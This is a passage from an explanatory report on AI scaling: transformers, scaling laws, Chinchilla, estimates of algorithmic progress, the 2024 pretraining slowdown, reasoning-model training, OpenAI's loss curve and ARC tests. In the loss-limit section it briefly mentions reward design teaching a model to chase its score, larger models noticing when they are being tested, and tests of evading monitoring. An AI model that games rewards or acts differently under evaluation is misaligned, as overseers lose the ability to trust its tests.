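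In the example, the query at "cabinet" might score 2 with the key of "keys" and 0 with its own key (the other words are left out here). The network raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 1, so "keys" gets 88% of the weight and "cabinet" gets 12%. If the values record whether a word is plural, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the weighted average is 0.88, which favours "are". The same calculation works if "keys" is 500 words back. But because the calculation ignores distance, the network needs separate information about each word's position.

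By 2017, researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks for about three years. The transformer's inventors, most of them at Google, found that they could keep the attention and remove the recurrence. The transformer's parts were familiar, but it rests on a new idea, since the previous AI cycle had nothing like this design.

Dropping the recurrence made training much easier to speed up. An LSTM can't process word 1,000 until it has finished word 999, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 consecutive steps. Much of a graphics processor, which is built for parallel work, stands idle during those steps. A transformer in training already has the whole text, so it can work on all 1,000 positions at the same time. Only its layers have to run in order, so a network with 50 layers takes about 50 consecutive steps. The drawback is that the transformer compares every word with every earlier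 one. That makes about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 words and four times as many for 2,000, but a graphics processor can handle the pairs in parallel.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its prediction loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 5.3 to about 0.5%.

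In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, showed that a transformer's loss falls along a smooth curve as the network, its training text and its training compute grow. A formula for such a curve is called a scaling law. The best-known one came from DeepMind two years later:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by too little text. DeepMind fitted all five numbers to experiments, so the formula describes the results but doesn't explain them. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so anyone with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger network and more text.

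OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) showed what scale could do with almost the same design as GPT-2 from the year before. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's later account of its models' prediction losses, describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model that could reliably write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters.

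Older systems needed a separate training run for each task, so this was a large step towards one method that works for many tasks. It also came as a surprise, because scaling laws forecast a model's loss but not which abilities will appear at a given loss. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly almost every time, while a version with 13 billion parameters did so only about half the time.

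### The Chinchilla correction

Putting GPT-3's numbers into DeepMind's formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or about 2.00. The penalty for too little text (0.25) is about four times the penalty for too few parameters (0.06), so GPT-3 was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

Kaplan's group had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. Under their rule, ten times the compute means about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. It then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers attributed the 2020 error to the small size of the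 networks tested, parameters left out of the count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

According to the DeepMind formula, a network with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would have matched GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute. The improvement comes from dividing compute better between model size and training data, and requires no new component or faster chip.

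### The Bitter Lesson

GPT-3 seemed to confirm an argument made a year earlier by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods able to use more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin", because computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. Somewhat later, far more computing power becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton therefore advises researchers to build in only methods for discovering things, not the knowledge they already have.

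This fits the earlier cases well, since more computing power did little for XCON's hand-written rules and a great deal for AlexNet.

If Sutton is right, "it only works because of the computing power" is a weak objection to today's AI. Most methods of the first two cycles couldn't have made good use of a million times more computing power, and finding one that can is an achievement in itself. But his lesson is too general to show which method will win. An LSTM also learns from examples and improves with more computing power, so finding out how much the transformer added required measurement.

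### Taking out one component at a time

The usual measure of progress from ideas is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a tenth of the operations, the gain is 10. The 44-fold improvement on AlexNet was a gain of this kind. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed the published results of hundreds of language models and estimated a gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Over a similar period, training compute grew about ten-million-fold.

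To find out what made up the 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | The extra operation that each unit applies to its total | 1.17 |
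| Rotary encoding | How the network records word positions | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers in a steady range | 1.87 |
| Simpler normalisation | The same, with less arithmetic | 1.09 |
| AdamW optimiser | How far each parameter moves at each step | 1.67 |
| Newer step-size schedules | How the steps shrink during training | Under 1.05 |

If these gains were independent, they would multiply, so a change that halves the compute and another that cuts it to a third would together cut it to a sixth. The group tested this by replacing four of the newer components at once, to approximate an early transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold difference, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. For all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, the predicted difference was 21.7-fold and the measured difference was 7.9-fold.

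The group suggests an analogy with cars. A Ford Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Anyone who judged engines by that test would overestimate how much they had improved. Similarly, an old component may do badly in a modern network mainly because the other components don't suit it.

Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the group took estimates from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (networks that use only some of their parameters for each token), up to 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With those included, the combined factor is about 76. The full gain to explain is 22,000, so a factor of about 290 remains unexplained.

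### A lead that grows with computing power

The group then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each architecture. After it subtracted the unavoidable loss, about 1.9 for its text, the remaining loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for the transformer and *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM, where *C* is compute.

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect on the compute required. To halve its remaining loss, a transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times the compute, while an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 18.

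The measured lead grew accordingly, from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017, it is about 77. The early-style transformer, which used older components, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the later refinements helped by about the same factor at every size.

The group defines a gain like this as a function, *f*(*C*), rather than a single number, because the gain may grow with the amount of computation. If the old method uses *C* operations, the new one matches its performance with *C* ÷ *f*(*C*). In a made-up example from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, mixture of experts might cut the operations needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 at 10^25 (Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

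The Chinchilla correction also matters more at larger scale, because Kaplan's rule goes further wrong as budgets grow. At the typical budget for a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the group's total comes to 3,360:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
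| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The first two rows together account for 3.12 of the total of 3.53, or 88%.

The two rows are not fully independent. The LSTMs in the comparison already had a good balance of parameters and text, while the transformer in the first row has Kaplan's bad one. The second row mostly removes that handicap. A well-balanced LSTM would therefore need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a well-balanced transformer, and the split between the rows partly reflects a mistake that researchers made in 2020 and corrected in 2022.

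The factor of 1,300 can't be divided into one share for the transformer and another for computing power, because their effects multiply. The extra compute would have achieved much less without the transformer. With no extra compute, the transformer would have been about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, which is useful but hardly revolutionary.

This also makes good ideas hard to recognise. The group points out that some methods may do worse than older ones at small scale but better at large scale, so a researcher with a small budget would reject them. That may partly explain why neural networks were out of fashion for two decades, although the lack of data mattered too.

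### How far to trust the 3,360

The largest test network had about 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 has 6,000 times as many. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 1 in 200. The largest transformer run, with 40 tokens per parameter, used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations. To reach the compute budgets of 2023, the group had to extend its curves to about 65,000 times that amount.

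Small errors grow over such a distance. If the true difference between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger than the measured one, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves are exactly right at 10^16 operations. The earlier estimate of 22,000 lies within that range. The figures have changed slightly between versions of the study. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes leads of 6, 28 and 91, while the current text has 7.9, 29 and 77.

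The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published very little on how to scale up LSTMs. The group tuned the step size for both models and found that adding a second LSTM layer worsened the results, but acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap.

The two big changes still provide most of the gain in the variations that the group tried, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total, which is probably in the thousands. Better data or many small omitted improvements could explain the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. The 22,000 may also be too high. The study cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for a statistical bias could reduce it about tenfold, because the models with the best methods also tended to be the largest.

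The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* raises a different objection. It lists techniques in recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the study never tested, including networks with hundreds of small experts and training to predict several tokens at once. This is a fair objection to applying the results to today's models, but the study covers innovations only up to 2023.

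### Estimates of more recent progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers newer models and uses a different measure. Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. It rates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on that scale, and a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

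To separate compute from methods, they assumed that

ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* measures how much compute helps and *b* covers everything else, including better data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the models differ in size but share the same methods, so any difference in ability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. For the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Better methods would then account for slightly more than half of the yearly improvement of 0.55 units.

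The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The first two Llama families give about 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and nobody knows why it differs. The full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Tracking the models with the most efficient methods, instead of the most capable models, gives a central figure of 9.

The third estimate comes from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

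That is low, as a rough calculation shows. Leaked data in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip could do at most 312 trillion operations a second. If it averaged a third of that, the total was about 2 × 10^25 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, and they can do far more. At the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, 4.1 times a year, compute would have increased 69-fold in three years.

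Some of the improvement didn't come from better text prediction. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction loss. Their scores on Anthropic's version of a combined ability scale still rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries tasks and gets rewards for success.

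Kaplan has evidence outsiders can't see, which makes the claim valuable but hard to check. Anthropic also says it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its experience may not be typical.

### How far they can all be right

| Estimate | Period | Progress measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2012 to 2023 | Text prediction | 22,000-fold in total, about 2.8-fold a year |
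| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | Text prediction, compared with an LSTM | 3,360-fold in total, about 2.1-fold a year |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to late 2025 | Scores on 38 tests | About 6-fold a year, possibly 1 to 50 |
| Kaplan | Recent years, up to 2026 | Overall capabilities | Methods contributed more than compute |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in dates and measures. The MIT study leaves out reinforcement learning, which became far more important after 2023. The three Sonnet models clearly improved on test scores but barely improved on prediction loss. Methods could have improved at a moderate rate until 2023 and faster since then, as companies put more people and money into the work.

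The choice of baseline is a harder problem. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same method and differ only in size, with each one trained on more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. The LSTM baseline therefore shows rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody has invented anything since the first model.

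This distortion matters most for comparisons across many years. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale. If so, the distortion probably has little effect on Kaplan's statement.

The sixfold estimate is more open to doubt. It assumes that *k* is constant, so that better methods reduce the computing power needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong and that they had too little data to test it. The MIT experiments suggest that it was wrong for the switch to the transformer, the largest improvement they studied. A sixfold annual saving may therefore hold for companies that train the largest models but not for a university laboratory with a few chips.

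The estimates also lead to different expectations about what would happen if computing power stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues think that algorithmic progress might slow down substantially, because there would be no larger scale at which new methods could bring gains. Anthropic's recent models seem to be evidence against this, since they improved a great deal without enormous training runs. But companies also need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, and nobody has yet seen how quickly methods improve when that supply stops growing.

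## The reported slowdown of 2024 and 2025 and what followed

Scaling laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that pretraining was no longer producing the expected improvements.

The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of the company's expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, which collected these reports in December 2024, adds that over the previous year the big developers had released small models that did surprisingly well, but no large model that was dramatically better.

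The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed. It wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained successfully, and that Anthropic was using it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. This would make commercial sense, because a company that can move most of a large model's ability into a small one has little reason to sell the large one when its price is much higher. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. The lack of a release is therefore weak evidence that a training run failed.

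### Text, small models and GPT-5

Developers also seemed likely to run out of text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. But at DeepMind's recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 operations needs only about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the supply. Using all 300 trillion would take about 270 times as much compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. Good text could still run short much earlier than this calculation suggests, because a lot of the supply is poor and companies often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

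Sara Hooker, who had led research at the AI company Cohere, argued more broadly in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance had become unpredictable, because new small models often beat old ones many times their size. For example, Cohere's Aya models with 8 billion parameters outperformed BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion. She expected more from better data and from computation used when a model answers. Her examples are good evidence that methods had improved, but they don't show that scaling had stopped working, since a larger model built with the new methods might be better still.

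GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* cites as a sign of how "uneventful" the model was that none of the 35 thoughts, all drafted before the launch, needed changing afterwards. The one thought added was a complaint that GPT-5, which decides how long to think about a question, often decided wrongly. Many users also found it worse to talk to than its predecessor.

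The disappointment worried people because so much money depended on steady progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned that AI progress might stall and cause a financial crash, although he thought it unlikely. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Morgan Stanley projected spending on data centres would reach $2.9 trillion by 2028. He adds that Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November 2025.

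### How reasoning models learn

By early 2025 the leading companies had turned to another way of improving their models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that this was awkward for lawmakers, whose rules mostly assumed that more advanced AI would come from more pretraining. OpenAI had released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full method for training one in January 2025. In outline, it works like this:

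1. The model receives a problem with an answer that a computer can check, such as a number or a working program, and writes several attempts at it.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The computer compares each reward with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

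Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the two right attempts score +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. DeepSeek also rescales the scores by how much they vary. Without being told how to reason, the model learns to write longer solutions, check them and start again after a mistake, because attempts that do so succeed more often. DeepSeek used this method on a model with no earlier training in reasoning, and the model's success rate on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

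As with AlexNet, the methods were already known. AlphaGo had improved by trial and reward in 2016. The new step was to apply trial and reward to a model that had learned from general text, which gave it a vast range of things to try.

Reasoning makes each question more expensive to answer because the model writes many more tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* finds that giving a model more computation per problem, or repeated attempts, typically raises its score linearly while the cost rises exponentially. If each tenfold increase in spending added 15 percentage points, going from 20% to 80% would cost 10,000 times as much. Further training can lower that cost, but relying only on longer thinking soon becomes very expensive.

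### Does the training add abilities?

Some researchers think this training only draws out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. One argument is that the model must occasionally solve a problem before training can reinforce anything. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested the idea in 2025. They let models try each problem up to hundreds of times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better when they had only one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Many attempts can make up for a low success rate. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256, since 1 − 0.98^256 = 0.994. Training that raised the 2%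 to 60% would greatly help anyone who asks once, but it would barely change the 256-attempt score.

Researchers at Nvidia soon reported a different result. After they trained a model for longer and on a wider range of problems, it could solve some that the original model never solved, however many attempts it made.

The disagreement is partly about what it means to have an ability. A program that lists every possible sequence of chess moves will eventually list a winning one, but nobody would say it can play chess. Similarly, a model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90% of the time completes the proof in about one attempt out of 38,000. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it completes the proof in 37% of attempts. Before that training, the model couldn't do the proof for practical purposes, even though it could already do every step. Training can also build on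 itself, because a model that has become reliable on easy problems starts to succeed occasionally on harder ones.

### OpenAI's record of prediction loss

Outsiders could only guess what had happened to pretraining until November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The essay gives the prediction loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the models were tested on a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training.

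GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Almost three years after GPT-4, the loss of GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4's. The loss then fell below 0.8 in 2026, and reached about 0.76 in the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the 2026 model about 47%. This difference compounds with each token, so across 100 tokens the newer model gives the actual text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

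The reports of 2024 were therefore right that pretraining at OpenAI had stalled, at least in the models most people used. Orion was an exception. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its loss was clearly lower. In December 2026 Kaplan, the Anthropic scientist behind the early scaling laws, responded to the essay. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports how he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the combined ability scale:

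| Model | Reasoning model? | Prediction loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o without reasoning training, so the larger training run had worked. But o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, which helps explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed people and why OpenAI put its effort elsewhere. GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling, because its base model was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4.

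Overall progress didn't slow in this period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own version of the scale has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Reasoning training helps most on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and many of the tests behind such scales are of this kind, so progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

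Pachocki attributes the fall in loss in 2026 mainly to long-running research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to AI assistance with that research. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for a jump of its own. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as crediting the gains it can identify to human research. It also mentions speculation that Anthropic had used a larger or better pretraining run. Because the trend is so steep, eight months of progress in two is a jump of only half a year by the AI Impacts formula, far below the ten years that count as moderate.

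### Doubts about the curve

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a company. The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure, and has suggested that the curve's shape may result from how OpenAI measured it. The set of test code is also small.

OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and this may have distorted the loss figures. Suppose a model has a total loss of 900 on a file of 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokeniser cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, the loss per token rises to about 0.95, although the model predicts the file just as well. So unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the flat stretch after GPT-4 may hide some progress. The change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, though. Microsoft has suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which would avoid the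 problem. It also reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test, so at least one other company has reached the same range.

The choice of test material could matter too. A model trained on more code, or on code in a similar style, would improve more on this test than on other text.

Pachocki admits that nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach on this code. If it is 0.6, GPT-4 removed about a fifth of GPT-3.5's avoidable loss, and the models of 2026 removed about half of what was left. If it is 0.3, those shares fall to only about an eighth and a quarter.

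OpenAI published the curve to propose a speed limit. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a bad basis for such a limit. His main reason, shown in the table above, is that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. In his words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

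The news site IT之家 summarises his two other objections. Companies could easily manipulate the measure once something depended on it, and a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can directly teach a model to chase its score. Anthropic's larger models score somewhat better than its smaller ones on the company's automated tests of behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But larger models are better at noticing when they are being tested, so Kaplan doesn't rely heavily on these scores. He would combine ability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies.

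Kaplan's first objection is hard to answer, and Pachocki had conceded much of it in his essay by noting that reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering loss. They seem to differ mostly over how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining.

### Steady loss and sudden abilities

Pachocki associates fluent conversation with a loss of 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning with 0.91, and major advances in mathematics and computer security with losses below 0.8. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but can't say what they will be. The models with the lowest loss also had the most reinforcement learning, so the pattern doesn't prove that lower loss caused the new abilities.

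Researchers had argued about sudden abilities before. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly succeeded. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that the scoring method caused much of the apparent jump. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets 70% of tokens right scores about 3%. At 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%, so steady improvement on individual tokens can produce a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, GPT-3's apparent jump became a mostly gradual improvement.

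This explains a good deal, but Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate, because a proof with one wrong step is invalid and a program with one serious bug may be useless. People who use a model, or who have to defend against it, therefore face a real threshold even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

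Average loss can also hide large changes in individual skills. Suppose a skill matters for only one token in a thousand, and the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by ln(90) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.0045. That drop would be too small to notice on a chart that runs from 0.99 to 0.76, although the model has gone from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. A smooth curve is thus compatible with very uneven changes in skills, and it is little help in predicting which dangerous abilities will come next.

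### Marcus, LeCun and Sutskever

Critics of large language models made several different predictions during the slowdown, and the later evidence doesn't treat them all alike.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued since 2022 that scaling was a trend, not a law of nature, and that it would not make language models reliable. He also predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. R&D World reports that Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* had seemed to endorse scaling, came to share Marcus's doubts about language models and praised him for speaking up early. Marcus was right about GPT-5 but, judging by the loss in 2026, wrong to think that scaling had run its course.

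His claim about reliability has held up better. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. If every question were equally hard, it would be right on about 91% of attempts, since 0.91^5 is about 0.62. More likely, the model always gets some questions right and is unreliable on others. Either way, an analyst who made mistakes that often would need supervision.

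Yann LeCun, who built the cheque-reading networks of the 1990s and left Meta in late 2025, thinks advanced AI needs a model of the physical world, learned from data such as video rather than mainly from text. In a 2022 interview, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He believed no future language model would learn this because nobody writes it down, but within about a year chatbots could say that the object would move.

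He also made a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens but only about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models do recover, and they often write far more than 10,000 tokens before reaching a correct answer. LeCun's broader claim, that text is a poor way to teach physical skills, remains open because success in mathematics and programming is little evidence either way.

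Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will end", because computing power was still growing but the internet's supply of text was not. In November 2025 he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He thought increasing scale a hundredfold would help but wouldn't transform everything, because models still generalise far worse than people.

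He was largely right about research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that about two years of research had gone into a 2026 pretraining run, and Pachocki and Anthropic give similar accounts. But much of that research went into improving pretraining, which has advanced faster than at any time since GPT-4.

### Chollet's tests

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, made the claim that is easiest to check, that language models mostly apply patterns from their training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and in 2019 he published a set of puzzles, later called ARC-AGI-1, to distinguish this ability from applying learned patterns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

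An enormous increase in scale barely raised scores at first, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. Chollet had been right that pretraining alone wouldn't solve the puzzles, and he accepted that o3 was a genuine breakthrough. He and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation then made harder puzzles for ARC-AGI-2.

Entrants beat that version in less than two years. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researcher Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% a year later and that four teams passed the prize threshold of 85%. The winners' announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says that Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, so it didn't need one of the big companies' models.

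ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Human testers can solve all of the games. The foundation's standard set-up lets a model keep only the notes it writes from one move to the next. With a "provider adapter", the developer's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

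| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Which column is fairer depends on the purpose. The standard set-up compares models on equal terms, but it discards their reasoning after every move, an odd handicap that human players don't face. The adapter column is probably the better guide to what these models can do, though other developers can't use OpenAI's adapter.

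ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In the standard set-up, the test cost less at the highest reasoning setting (about $26,000) than at the medium one ($48,000), because the model needed fewer moves. It turned each unfamiliar game into a short list of logical rules and created its own shorthand to keep track of them.

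Among the other critics, Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols, and LeCun that it needs an internal model of its surroundings. GPT-6 Astra used both, but its developers didn't have to build them in as separate parts. The rules resemble those of an expert system, except that the program wrote them itself.

The foundation doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and no element of chance, unlike most real situations. Counting actions also leaves out a model's training data, which is far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. If training is included, people still learn much more efficiently, so Chollet's original complaint still holds. But his prediction about what language models couldn't do has failed three times in two years,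 if reasoning models count as language models. The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas rather than just apply known ones.

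## Longer tasks and AI that speeds up AI research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, counted in the time they take a skilled person. On this measure, the best public models went from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. METR also concluded in November that AI was probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

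### How METR measures a time horizon

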